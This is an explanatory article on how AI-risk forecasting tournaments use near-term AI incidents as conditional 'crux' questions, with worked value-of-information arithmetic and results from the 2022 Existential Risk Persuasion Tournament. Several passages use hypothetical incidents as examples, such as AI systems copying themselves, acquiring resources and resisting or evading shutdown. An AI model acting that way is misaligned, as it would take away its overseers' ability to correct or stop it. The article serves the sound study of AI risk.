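# AI incidents as conditional and crux questions in forecasting tournaments

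## Near-term AI incidents as conditions in long-range forecasts

Some forecasts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence are conditional. Researchers ask how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, and how that probability would change if a particular AI incident came first, such as an accident that kills thousands of people before 2030 or a system that copies itself and resists shutdown. Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute has put such questions to AI experts and to generalist forecasters with strong track records. Users of the public platform Metaculus have forecast on linked questions with the same structure. The answers show what evidence people who disagree about AI risk say would change their minds, and they identify events to watch for while there is still time to respond.

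### Why researchers ask about 2030 to learn about 2100

Forecasting research depends on scoring forecasts against outcomes. A forecaster gives the probability of an event, and once the outcome is known, a scoring rule measures how far off the forecast was. The common Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09, and lower scores are better. Over many questions, the scores separate skill from luck, and forecasters learn from them where they go wrong.

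Questions about 2100 can't be scored in time to help anyone who needs an answer now. By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 near-term questions from its 2022 tournament, according to its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, but the questions about 2100 had another 75 years to run. Extinction forecasts have a further problem, because if humanity does go extinct, nobody will be left to score them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Short-run questions resolve cleanly but may have little to do with the long-run danger, while the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, by which time it could be too late to act.

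Accuracy on short-range questions is not clear evidence of accuracy on long-range ones. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) notes that most evidence on human forecasting comes from geopolitical questions with horizons of up to two years. In one large comparison, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Some evidence suggests that experts can beat simple extrapolation from past frequencies over 25 years, at least on certain kinds of question, but they do much worse at that range than over two years. Nobody knows how far accuracy falls over many decades.

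Researchers look for a question that resolves sooner and bears on the distant one. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of forecasting whether climate change will kill or displace more than 2 billion people by 2100. Knowing the average global temperature in 2040 would not settle that question, but it could improve the forecast. Karger and Tetlock's proposal applied the same idea to existential risk and also asked forecasters to arrange such indicators in a conditional tree, a branching sequence in which each event changes the probability of later events and of the final outcome. To draw the tree, forecasters have to state how they think the early events connect to that outcome.

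This leaves most of the difficulty in place. In 2030 researchers will be able to score a forecast that an incident would happen by 2030, but not the forecaster's judgment of what the incident implies for 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues do not know how far anyone should trust one side's estimate for 2100 if that side turns out to be mostly right about the AI of 2030.

### The arithmetic of a conditional forecast

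The *ultimate question*, or U, is the long-range outcome of interest, here "AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100". A *crux*, or C, is a nearer-term question whose answer a forecaster expects to change the probability of U. One candidate that Rosenberg and colleagues tested was whether an AI system would, by 2030, cause more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage within three days. They labelled it "Warning shot", the usual name for an AI incident that causes or nearly causes harm and that people take as a sign of greater danger to come. The criteria differ between studies. One of the warning shots in McCaslin and colleagues requires no deaths and would occur if AI systems froze the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year.

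Suppose a forecaster gives U a probability of 10%, gives the incident a probability of 20%, and would put U at 30% if the incident happened. These numbers determine the probability of U if the incident doesn't happen. Out of 100 equally likely futures, the incident happens in 20, and 6 of those end in catastrophe. Since 10 of the 100 end in catastrophe, the other 4 must be among the 80 futures without the incident, which gives a probability of 5%. The forecaster has therefore implied, perhaps without noticing, that reaching 2030 without the incident would halve the risk.

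The general rule is the law of total probability:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not-C) × P(U|not-C)

Here P(U|C) means the probability of U given that C happens, and in the example, 10% = 20% × 30% + 80% × 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues asked each participant for P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), then used the rule to calculate P(U|not-C).

The rule also sets a ceiling. The last term cannot be negative, so P(C) × P(U|C) can never exceed P(U), and dividing by P(C) gives:

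P(U|C) ≤ P(U) / P(C)

Forecasts are inconsistent if they put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, the chance of the incident at 10%, and the chance of catastrophe after the incident at 50%, because the last two numbers imply at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants who gave inconsistent forecasts like this to revise them.

The ceiling most restricts people who start with a very low probability of catastrophe. Someone at 0.1% who gives an incident a 10% chance cannot expect to end above 1% if it happens, and can reach 1% only by holding that catastrophe is impossible without the incident. To expect the incident to raise their forecast to 5%, they would have to give it at most a 2% chance. A skeptic may be stubborn, but small expected updates are not evidence of it, because they follow from the low starting probability.

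Forecasters also cannot coherently expect to become more worried on balance. The two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average to the present one. If a forecast is more likely to rise than to fall, the possible fall must be larger than the possible rise. On a call, one of the skeptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues estimated perhaps a 50% chance that the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. The skeptic then realized that their present forecast might be too low and raised it tenfold.

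The absence of an incident is therefore also evidence. In the example above, having no incident is four times as likely as having one, and it lowers the forecast from 10% to 5%. The forecast can change before the deadline. If the incident is equally likely in either half of the period, and its timing does not affect what follows, then a first half without an incident rules out 10 of the 100 futures, 3 of them catastrophic. That leaves 7 catastrophic futures out of 90, or about 7.8%. The absence of an incident should reassure forecasters more if they thought one was likely. Had they given the incident a 1% chance instead of 20%, its absence would lower the forecast only from 10% to about 9.8%.

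Rosenberg and colleagues studied a question about whether a group such as ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, would conclude by 2030 that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. A "no" would make the more worried participants less worried, because AI would have advanced for years without such a group finding those abilities.

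An incident need not raise the estimate. A forecaster who expects a disaster to frighten governments into effective action may put P(U|C) below P(U), and the absence of a disaster would then raise the estimate. P(U|C) can also differ from P(U) without C causing the difference. Strict new AI regulation might reduce risk and still go with a higher estimate, if a forecaster thinks governments would pass it only after AI had become alarming. Judging by their written reasons, most participants treated the condition as evidence about what the world would be like in 2030.

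### Cruxes and red flags

People arguing about AI often use "crux" for any event that would change their minds dramatically. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a *red flag* if it would greatly raise a forecaster's estimate and a *green flag* if it would greatly lower it, however unlikely the event is. They keep "crux" for a question that is informative in expectation, with the size of each possible update weighted by its probability.

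The invented numbers below illustrate the difference. Each row describes a forecaster who starts at 10%. The last column gives the average size of the change, weighted by how likely each answer is.

| Event before 2030 | Chance it happens | Estimate if it does | Estimate if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious AI incident | 20% | 30% | 5% | 8 points |
| Extreme AI incident | 0.5% | 80% | about 9.6% | 0.7 points |
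| Boston Red Sox win the World Series | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The extreme incident is more frightening and would move the forecaster by 70 points, but it has only a 1-in-200 chance of happening. Its absence would teach the forecaster almost nothing, so the forecaster should expect to learn far less from it than from the milder incident. The baseball question comes from Karger and colleagues, who use it as an example of a question with no bearing on AI risk. They illustrate the tradeoff between probability and impact with examples from war. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would sharply raise the risk of nuclear extinction, but its probability is tiny, below 0.001% in their illustration. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea that kill a few people are far more likely, perhaps 1% to 10%, but would barely change the long-run risk. A good question falls between these two examples in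 both probability and impact.

McCaslin and colleagues used a version of this in their interviews, looking for indicator events that the interviewee thought at least 10% likely, in some cases conditional on an earlier event in the tree. Both studies then ranked their questions by *value of information*, a logarithmic measure related to the last column in the table.

Red flags are more useful for emergency planning, which prepares for improbable events, while cruxes are usually more informative for choosing what to research or monitor over the next few years. The same incident can be a crux for one person and only a red flag for another, because the label depends on how likely each of them thinks it is. This often happens between people who disagree about AI. Someone who says an incident would change their mind may therefore still be nearly certain of keeping their current view, because they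 think the incident is very unlikely.

### The forecasters and the organizations

Most of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which builds on earlier research by its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock. According to *About FRI*, it develops forecasting methods for high-stakes decisions, including those on AI, biological weapons and nuclear risk. Three of its projects are relevant here. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, by FRI's count 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The conditional-tree study drew its questions from interviews with 24 people, 21 of them experts. The third project, in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would bring them closer. Its 22 participants were eleven "skeptics", who had put AI extinction by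 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and eleven "concerned" participants, whom the organizers expected to put AI catastrophe above 10%.

A superforecaster is a generalist with a strong record of accuracy on short-range questions. The word comes from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting research effort that gave the name to the top 2% of its forecasters, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*. Good Judgment Inc. now awards the title officially. The studies use the word a little more loosely. Of the eight superforecasters who rated questions for McCaslin and colleagues, seven held the title and one had a comparable record without it. In the adversarial collaboration, nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, while all the concerned participants were domain experts. A difference between the two camps could therefore reflect their views on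 AI, their training or their forecasting habits, and the design cannot separate these.

Metaculus is an online platform that gathers forecasts from its users and publishes a community prediction. It handles conditional forecasts with *conditional pairs*, which join a "parent" question to a "child". In the example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, the parent is whether Microsoft's search engine Bing reaches 5% of the market by March 2024, and the child is whether the value of Alphabet, Google's owner, falls below $1 trillion by 2025. Users forecast the child twice, once assuming the answer to the parent is yes and once assuming it is no. In the notation above, they state both P(U|C) and P(U|not-C), whereas the institute's participants in the adversarial collaboration stated only P(U|C).

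### Different ultimate questions

The studies use different definitions of U. In the tournament and the conditional-tree study, U was extinction, defined as the human population falling below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a direct or proximate cause. The adversarial collaboration used *existential catastrophe*, which covers both extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse means that either world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below 1 million, in either case for at least a million years starting before 2100.

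The collaboration's definition is mostly broader than the tournament's, since it includes ruined societies of far more than 5,000 people. But a population that dropped to 4,000 in 2090 and then recovered would count as extinct in the tournament and not as an existential catastrophe in the collaboration. The causation requirements also differ. The tournament required AI to be substantially involved within the year before the event. The collaboration required more than 80% of a panel of researchers to believe that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022.

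Probabilities from different studies therefore cannot be compared directly, even when they come from the same kind of forecaster. The wording of a question visibly affects forecasts near zero. One skeptic in the collaboration raised their forecast partly because they noticed that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died in 2120 or 2220. The same person later lowered it from 0.3% to 0.2%, partly because they worked out that the $1 trillion threshold implied the death of at least about 85% of the world's population.

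## How the informativeness of an incident question is calculated

Value of information (VOI) measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to a question to change their probability of catastrophe. It can therefore rank possible AI incidents by how much people would learn from watching for them. The calculation uses the forecaster's probability of the catastrophe, P(U), of the incident, P(C), and of the catastrophe if the incident happens, P(U|C), along with a measure of how far a forecast moves.

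### Value of information

The Forecasting Research Institute measures the change with the log score, an alternative to the Brier score. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so scores nearer to zero are better. In base-10 logarithms, which match the institute's published figures, a forecaster who puts catastrophe at 20% scores about −0.70 if it happens and about −0.10 if it doesn't.

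Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, uses this score to compare two forecasts. Suppose new evidence moves someone from 20% to 28%, and 28% is the right probability given that evidence. The KL divergence is how much worse their log score would be, on average, if they ignored the evidence and stayed at 20%. It is zero when the two forecasts are the same and grows as they move apart. For a new forecast p and an old forecast q:

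KL(p ‖ q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

A question has two possible answers, and each would lead to its own new forecast. VOI is the average of the two divergences, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not-C) × KL(P(U|not-C) ‖ P(U))

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an invented forecaster, Alice, who puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 20%. The crux question is whether AI will, by 2030, show behavior aimed at copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

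| | AI shows the behavior | AI doesn't show it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's probability of this answer | 35% | 65% |
| Her estimate of catastrophe afterwards | 28% | 15.7% |
| KL divergence from 20% | 0.0080 | 0.0027 |
| Divergence × probability | 0.0028 | 0.0017 |

If AI shows the behavior, Alice would raise her forecast of catastrophe from 20% to 28%. If catastrophe then follows, the new forecast scores better than the old one by log(28/20), or about 0.146. If it doesn't, the new forecast scores worse by log(80/72), or about 0.046. Weighting the gain by 28% and the loss by 72% gives an average gain of about 0.008. The last row of the table adds up to a VOI of about 0.0045, nearly two-fifths of which comes from the case where AI doesn't show the behavior.

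Statisticians call this quantity the mutual information between C and U. It is also the amount by which Alice should expect her uncertainty to fall, if entropy is the measure of uncertainty:

H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − P(not-U) × log P(not-U)

Entropy is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. At Alice's current forecast of 20%, it is about 0.217. Seeing the behavior would raise it to about 0.258, because her new forecast of 28% would be closer to 50%. An alarming incident can therefore be very informative and still leave a forecaster less sure. Not seeing the behavior would lower entropy to about 0.189. The weighted average of the two results is about 0.213, which is lower than the current entropy by the VOI of 0.0045. An appendix by McCaslin and colleagues equates KL divergence with the fall in entropy for a "yes" answer alone, but the two are equal only on average over both answers.

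The Forecasting Research Institute's public software for these scores, the *voivod* package, has one function for forecasts that include P(U|not-C) and another for forecasts that omit it, so it has to be calculated from the other three probabilities. If forecasters are asked for P(U|not-C) directly, their answer may contradict the other three.

### Percent of maximum and the choice of logarithms

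A VOI of 0.0045 means little by itself. To put it in context, Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the most informative question possible, which is U itself. Someone who learned for certain whether catastrophe would happen would have no uncertainty left, so the maximum VOI equals the entropy of U. The percent of maximum VOI (POM VOI) is:

POM VOI = VOI / H(U)

Alice's POM VOI is 0.0045 / 0.217, or about 2.1%. She expects the answer about self-copying AI to remove about a fiftieth of her uncertainty about catastrophe. The base of the logarithm cancels out, so POM VOI is the same in any base. McCaslin and colleagues developed the measure because they found raw VOI hard to interpret. They did so only after collecting their forecasts, so their participants were not trying to maximize it.

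Dividing by the maximum VOI matters most for skeptics. That maximum is about 0.24 for someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%, but only about 0.0034 for someone who puts it at 0.1%. The skeptic is already almost sure of the answer, and learning it would most likely just confirm their view. A mediocre question can therefore easily have a higher raw VOI for a worried forecaster than the best possible question has for a skeptic. POM VOI removes this effect, but equal percentages then stand for very different amounts of information. Two percent of the skeptic's maximum is about a seventieth of two percent of the worried forecaster's.

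Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because many of their participants were changing probabilities that were near zero. In their view, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than a rise from 15% to 18%, even though it is only a thirtieth as large in percentage points. A measure based on the Brier score would do badly here because the expected improvement in that score is the square of the change, so the larger rise would count 900 times as much as the smaller one.

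With KL divergence, the rise from 15% to 18% still counts nearly nine times as much as the rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, so the logarithm alone does not produce the order the authors wanted. POM VOI produces it by dividing by the entropy, which makes the rise from 0.1% to 0.2% about 4.9% of the forecaster's maximum and the rise from 15% to 18% about 0.8%. Anyone who shares the authors' view of small probabilities should therefore rank questions by POM VOI.

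Both studies calculate the scores for each forecaster before summarizing the group. Rosenberg and colleagues mostly report medians, and the median VOI and median POM VOI for the same question may come from different forecasters. McCaslin and colleagues report mean POM VOI, which a few forecasters with large expected changes can raise.

The POM VOI of two questions together is not necessarily the sum of their separate scores. Two incidents that would both reveal AI seeking power provide much of the same information, so if each has a POM VOI of 5%, their combined score may be much less than 10%. The combined score can also be higher than the sum if one incident is alarming only in combination with the other. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for forecasts conditional on several events at once, so their scores apply to one question at a time.

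### How a dramatic incident can score low

A hypothetical skeptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the chance of a deadly AI incident by 2030 at 0.25%. If the incident happened, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 1.3%, a thirteen-fold increase. The KL divergence of this update is about 0.0093, more than the 0.0080 for Alice's move from 20% to 28%.

But the skeptic thinks there is only a 1-in-400 chance of making that change, and multiplying by this 0.25% reduces its contribution to about 0.000023. In the other 399 cases, the estimate falls from 0.1% to about 0.097%, which adds almost nothing. Dividing the total by the skeptic's maximum of 0.0034 gives a POM VOI of about 0.7%. Alice's question scores three times as high, although her estimate would rise by only two-fifths.

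The incident's rarity is only part of the explanation. Out of 10 million equally likely futures, the skeptic expects the incident in 25,000, and 325 of those end in catastrophe. They expect 10,000 catastrophes in total, so about 97% of them happen without the incident occurring first. Watching for the incident therefore reveals little about most of the catastrophes the skeptic expects. If they instead believed that no catastrophe could happen without the incident, their estimate after it would be 40%, and the POM VOI would be about 79%. A rare event can be highly informative about an even rarer one if it precedes most occurrences of the rarer event.

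A more probable incident can also have a VOI of zero. In the data in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository, a skeptic with the alias Eve put the probability of catastrophe at 3%. One question was whether, before 2030, at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks would rely on AI and a cybersecurity breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. Eve gave this a 15% chance, but would have kept the 3% estimate if it happened. By the law of total probability, Eve's estimate if it did not happen must also be 3%, so the VOI is zero.

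Karger and colleagues had earlier proposed an "Evidence Ratio" that does not account for how likely an event is. Its numerator is the gap between forecasters' average estimates of the final outcome if the event happens and if it doesn't. Its denominator is the average spread of their estimates within each case, plus a small constant. An extreme and nearly impossible incident could therefore score very well, although their paper advises against choosing such events. The ratio also combines the size of the change with how closely forecasters agree afterwards, whereas the institute's later work measures agreement separately.

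### Value of discrimination

Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how an answer is likely to change the disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues again start from the log score. They take what Alice would gain by switching to Bob's forecast if Bob is right, and add what Bob would gain by switching to Alice's if Alice is right. If their forecasts are a and b, their disagreement is:

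D(a, b) = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a)

On this scale, forecasts of 60% and 1% are about 1.28 apart. VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement to expect once the answer is known:

VOD = D now − [P*(C) × D if C + P*(not-C) × D if not-C]

A question with a positive VOD is a *convergent crux*, which should bring the two people closer together. If the VOD is negative, the question is a *divergent crux* and should move them further apart. Dividing VOD by the present disagreement gives the percent of maximum VOD, where 100% means the two expect to agree completely.

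P*(C) is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, calculated as the geometric mean of their odds. The authors convert each probability into odds, multiply the two odds, take the square root and convert the result back into a probability. If Alice gives the crux 1% and Bob gives it 44%, the compromise is about 8.2%, well below the ordinary average of 22.5%. The authors prefer a geometric mean because they regard probabilities as more multiplicative than additive. Using odds also ensures that the pooled probabilities of C and not-C add up to 100%. A geometric mean of the probabilities would give 6.6% for C and 74.5% for not-C, which add up to only about 81%.

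Those numbers come from the authors' example of a nearly perfect convergent crux, which is whether AI causes "transformative" economic growth by 2030. The Alice in this example is a different person from the Alice above.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, present estimate | 1% | 40% |
| Chance of transformative growth | 1% | 44% |
| Catastrophe if growth comes | 90% | 90% |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | about 0.1% | about 0.7% |

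Alice and Bob's disagreement is about 0.71, nearly all of it over whether the growth will come. If it does, both go to 90% and no disagreement remains. If it doesn't, both end below 1% and only about 0.005 remains, so VOD is 99.3% of its maximum. They agree in either case, but not on a compromise between their current forecasts, since they end up either much more worried than Bob is now or less worried than Alice is now.

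A change to Alice's views turns this into a divergent crux. Suppose she agrees with Bob that growth has a 44% chance, but thinks it has no bearing on catastrophe, so her forecast of catastrophe stays at 1% either way. If growth happens, Bob's forecast rises to 90% and their disagreement increases to about 2.63. If it doesn't, his forecast falls to 0.7% and they almost agree. Their average disagreement, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is about 1.16, compared with 0.71 now, so VOD is about −0.45.

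This result depends heavily on the logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the expected gap between Alice and Bob rises only from 39 to about 39.3. People should expect their forecasts to stay the same on average after learning the answer, so when two people agree on P(C), the expected gap in percentage points can change only if one answer would reverse which of them has the higher forecast. Here "no growth" would leave Bob slightly less worried than Alice, which accounts for the extra 0.3 points.

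The compromise probability can matter just as much. If this Alice gives growth a 1% chance instead of 44%, the compromise falls back to 8.2%, a probability that neither she nor Bob holds. That lowers the expected disagreement to about 0.22 and makes the question strongly convergent, even though Bob, using his own 44%, should still expect the disagreement to grow.

### Cause, action and accuracy

VOI does not show direction, so an incident that would greatly raise a forecaster's estimate can score the same as one that would greatly lower it. A high score also does not mean that the incident would cause the change in risk. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their conditional trees to be causal, and did not ask interviewees whether they were. Karger and colleagues suggest isolating a policy's effect by asking what would happen if a government acted immediately and everything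 else stayed the same. The questions about AI incidents did not include such an instruction.

The score also doesn't measure whether the answer would change anyone's decisions, which is what value of information usually means in decision theory. Jackson (2024), in *voi for Value of Information calculation*, describes a decision-theoretic framework for estimating the expected value of particular kinds of information. In such a framework, information that could not change any choice has no value, however much it changes beliefs. Suppose a government would require licenses for large AI models if it put the risk of catastrophe above 1%. If it shared the invented skeptic's views, the deadly incident would raise its estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% and change its policy, even though the question's POM VOI is only 0.7%. If it shared the views of the Alice who starts at 20%, the question about self-copying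 AI would score 2.1% but would not affect its policy, because its estimate would stay above 1% whatever the answer.

The formula calculates the expected gain in log score from the forecaster's own probabilities, without testing whether they are right. Someone convinced that a Red Sox victory would foreshadow the end of the world could therefore give the baseball question a high VOI. Rosenberg and colleagues partly address this with an alternative score that combines one camp's changes in forecast with the other camp's probability for the crux, to show how much one side expects the other to learn. If a worried forecaster gave the invented skeptic's incident a 5% chance, they would expect the skeptic to learn about twenty times as much as the skeptic expects to. Rosenberg and colleagues see a large difference between the two rankings as an opportunity for a bet on who will be surprised.

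## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Much of the Forecasting Research Institute's interest in cruxes comes from its 2022 tournament. After four months of discussion, the median AI expert still thought human extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. Yet the participants who were most and least worried about AI made similar forecasts for the next few years.

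### Stages, participants and rewards

Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, described the design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first worked alone, giving probabilities and written reasons before they saw anyone else's. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

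Every participant had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe and a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions. Clancy (2023) counts 59 questions in all in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. The institute's later figure of 172 apparently comes from counting each date and part of a question separately.

Of the 80 experts, 32 specialized in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general. Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These two numbers must have been swapped, because the same summary reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

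The experts were volunteers chosen from about 500 applicants, and Karger calls them a convenience sample. About 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That could have raised the experts' estimates. Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy to take part, which would have lowered the estimates. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks weren't real, so those who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

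The organizers set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. A payment in 2100 would be too distant to motivate participants, so the organizers used *reciprocal scoring* for the long-range questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts, and the organizers scored those predictions. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people who tried to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate on short-range questions as people paid for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive. No one knows whether the method also improves forecasts about 2100. The headline estimates are mostly participants' own forecasts, which the organizers did not directly reward.

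To encourage persuasion, the organizers paid cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. Participants wrote more than five million words.

### The AI estimates

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Hadshar reports these medians:

| AI causes | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
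|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probability, about 0.004%, of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, so the experts were not more alarmed about every risk. Forecasters can use past data to estimate the risk from asteroids, but there are no comparable data for advanced AI.

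People who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth on reciprocal scoring, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though the expert figure comes from only five people. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right. The superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting one another, and they predicted the experts' views no better than the experts did. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

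Estimates of very small probabilities may also be unreliable, whoever makes them. Several hundred members of the public answered the same questions, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. After the organizers showed them the known probabilities of some rare events, the median fell to 1 in 30 million. In a follow-up without the rarest of these examples, several people simply chose the lowest number offered. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried this on experts or superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities and might be harder to sway.

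### Four months of argument

The median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 began at 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters, and ended at 3% and 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start.

Karger doubts that even this change is evidence of persuasion. AI safety was getting more attention at the time, which could have reassured the experts. Dropout was also uneven, at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, which makes changes between the early and late stages hard to interpret. The organizers could not study convergence on the short-range questions because too few people had answered them both early and late.

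*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) calls it puzzling that rational forecasters with an incentive to persuade each other did not converge. The peer-reviewed version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025), suggests that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and done so more freely on questions where they could never be proved wrong. As evidence, it reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and that they overestimated how worried other people were.

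The critics' simpler explanation was that the debate had been too superficial to change anyone's mind. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who suggested in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that many participants had never met the arguments about AI extinction before. Alexander doubted that even a smart person could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other topics. He added that some of the "AI experts" might have been people who build robot arms.

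Peter McCluskey, a participant who was worried about AI, reported seeing nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters saw recent progress as more hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look at it closely. If that was typical, the superforecasters never encountered the strongest argument for high risk. But another participant complained that the worried side had only a superficial grasp of machine learning.

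The format probably did not help participants persuade each other. Damien Laird, also a participant, could not recall ever having a comment-thread conversation that changed minds on both sides, and wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. Experts and superforecasters had been forecasting for months by the time they met in mixed teams, and one participant recalled that nobody had to post in the forum at that stage.

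Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, accepts part of this criticism. Karger thought some were excellent but said others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In some exchanges, an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Karger would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. But Karger also notes that critics can say of any study that participants should have thought for longer, and that participants in this one engaged more than those in earlier studies of the same risks. The institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration partly tested the critics' explanation by giving participants more hours and limiting the topic to AI. The two sides still ended far apart,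 with median forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 of 0.12% among skeptics and 20% among concerned participants.

### What the AI questions covered

Most of the tournament's AI questions were about capabilities, spending and economic effects. Those due to resolve soonest included the cost of computing for the largest AI experiment by 2024 and scores on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks, which test mathematics, academic knowledge and understanding of long texts. Others were about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad or write three *New York Times* bestsellers. Some forecasts were about when enough computing power would be available for transformative AI, and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares them with estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

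According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the questions with 2030 deadlines include US spending on computer research, labor force participation in rich countries, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists.

None of the AI questions in the institute's accounts is about an AI incident short of catastrophe. For other risks, the organizers asked about smaller disasters, such as the use of nuclear weapons with significant casualties or health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths.

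The closest question to one about AI incidents was on an AI catastrophe by 2030, and it would have made a poor crux. For an expert with both median views (0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030 and 3% for extinction by 2100), reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would lower the extinction forecast only to about 2.7%, even if every such catastrophe ended in extinction. A superforecaster with the median views would go from 0.38% to 0.37%.

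The tournament had no conditional questions about AI extinction either. The organizers did ask some in a survey afterwards, where the condition was the arrival of advanced AI by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transforms the world about as profoundly. Transformative AI meant that world output in one year exceeds the previous record by more than 15%. Hadshar sets the answers beside the same respondents' tournament forecasts:

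| Median probability | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The superforecasters' estimate conditional on AGI is more than four times their unconditional one, and the experts' is three times theirs, but the two rows use differently worded questions. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, while the survey asked for the probability of "human extinction" and gave no further details. In the main tournament, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 from any cause was 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts of all kinds. These figures are the same as the survey's figures conditional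 on AGI, so the condition may have hardly changed the forecasts, and much of the apparent increase may come from counting other causes of extinction. The match could also be a coincidence, since not everyone answered the survey and its experts were all AI specialists.

Transformative AI is a weak crux even if the survey answers are taken at face value. In the tournament, superforecasters gave growth above 15% a 2% to 3% chance before 2100, and AI experts gave it 25%. The question's POM VOI is about 1.2% using the superforecasters' median answers and about 0.8% using the experts'. The true values are probably lower, because such growth is less likely by 2070 than by 2100. The superforecasters' value is low because they thought such growth very unlikely, while the experts' is low because the growth would raise their estimate only from 2% to 3%.

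### Agreement about the near term

Karger and colleagues ranked the participants by how worried they were about AI, then compared the short-range forecasts of the most and least worried thirds. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the two groups' medians differed much on only a few of these questions. If the most worried third had expected much faster progress by 2024, the outcome would have favored one group's forecasts over the other's.

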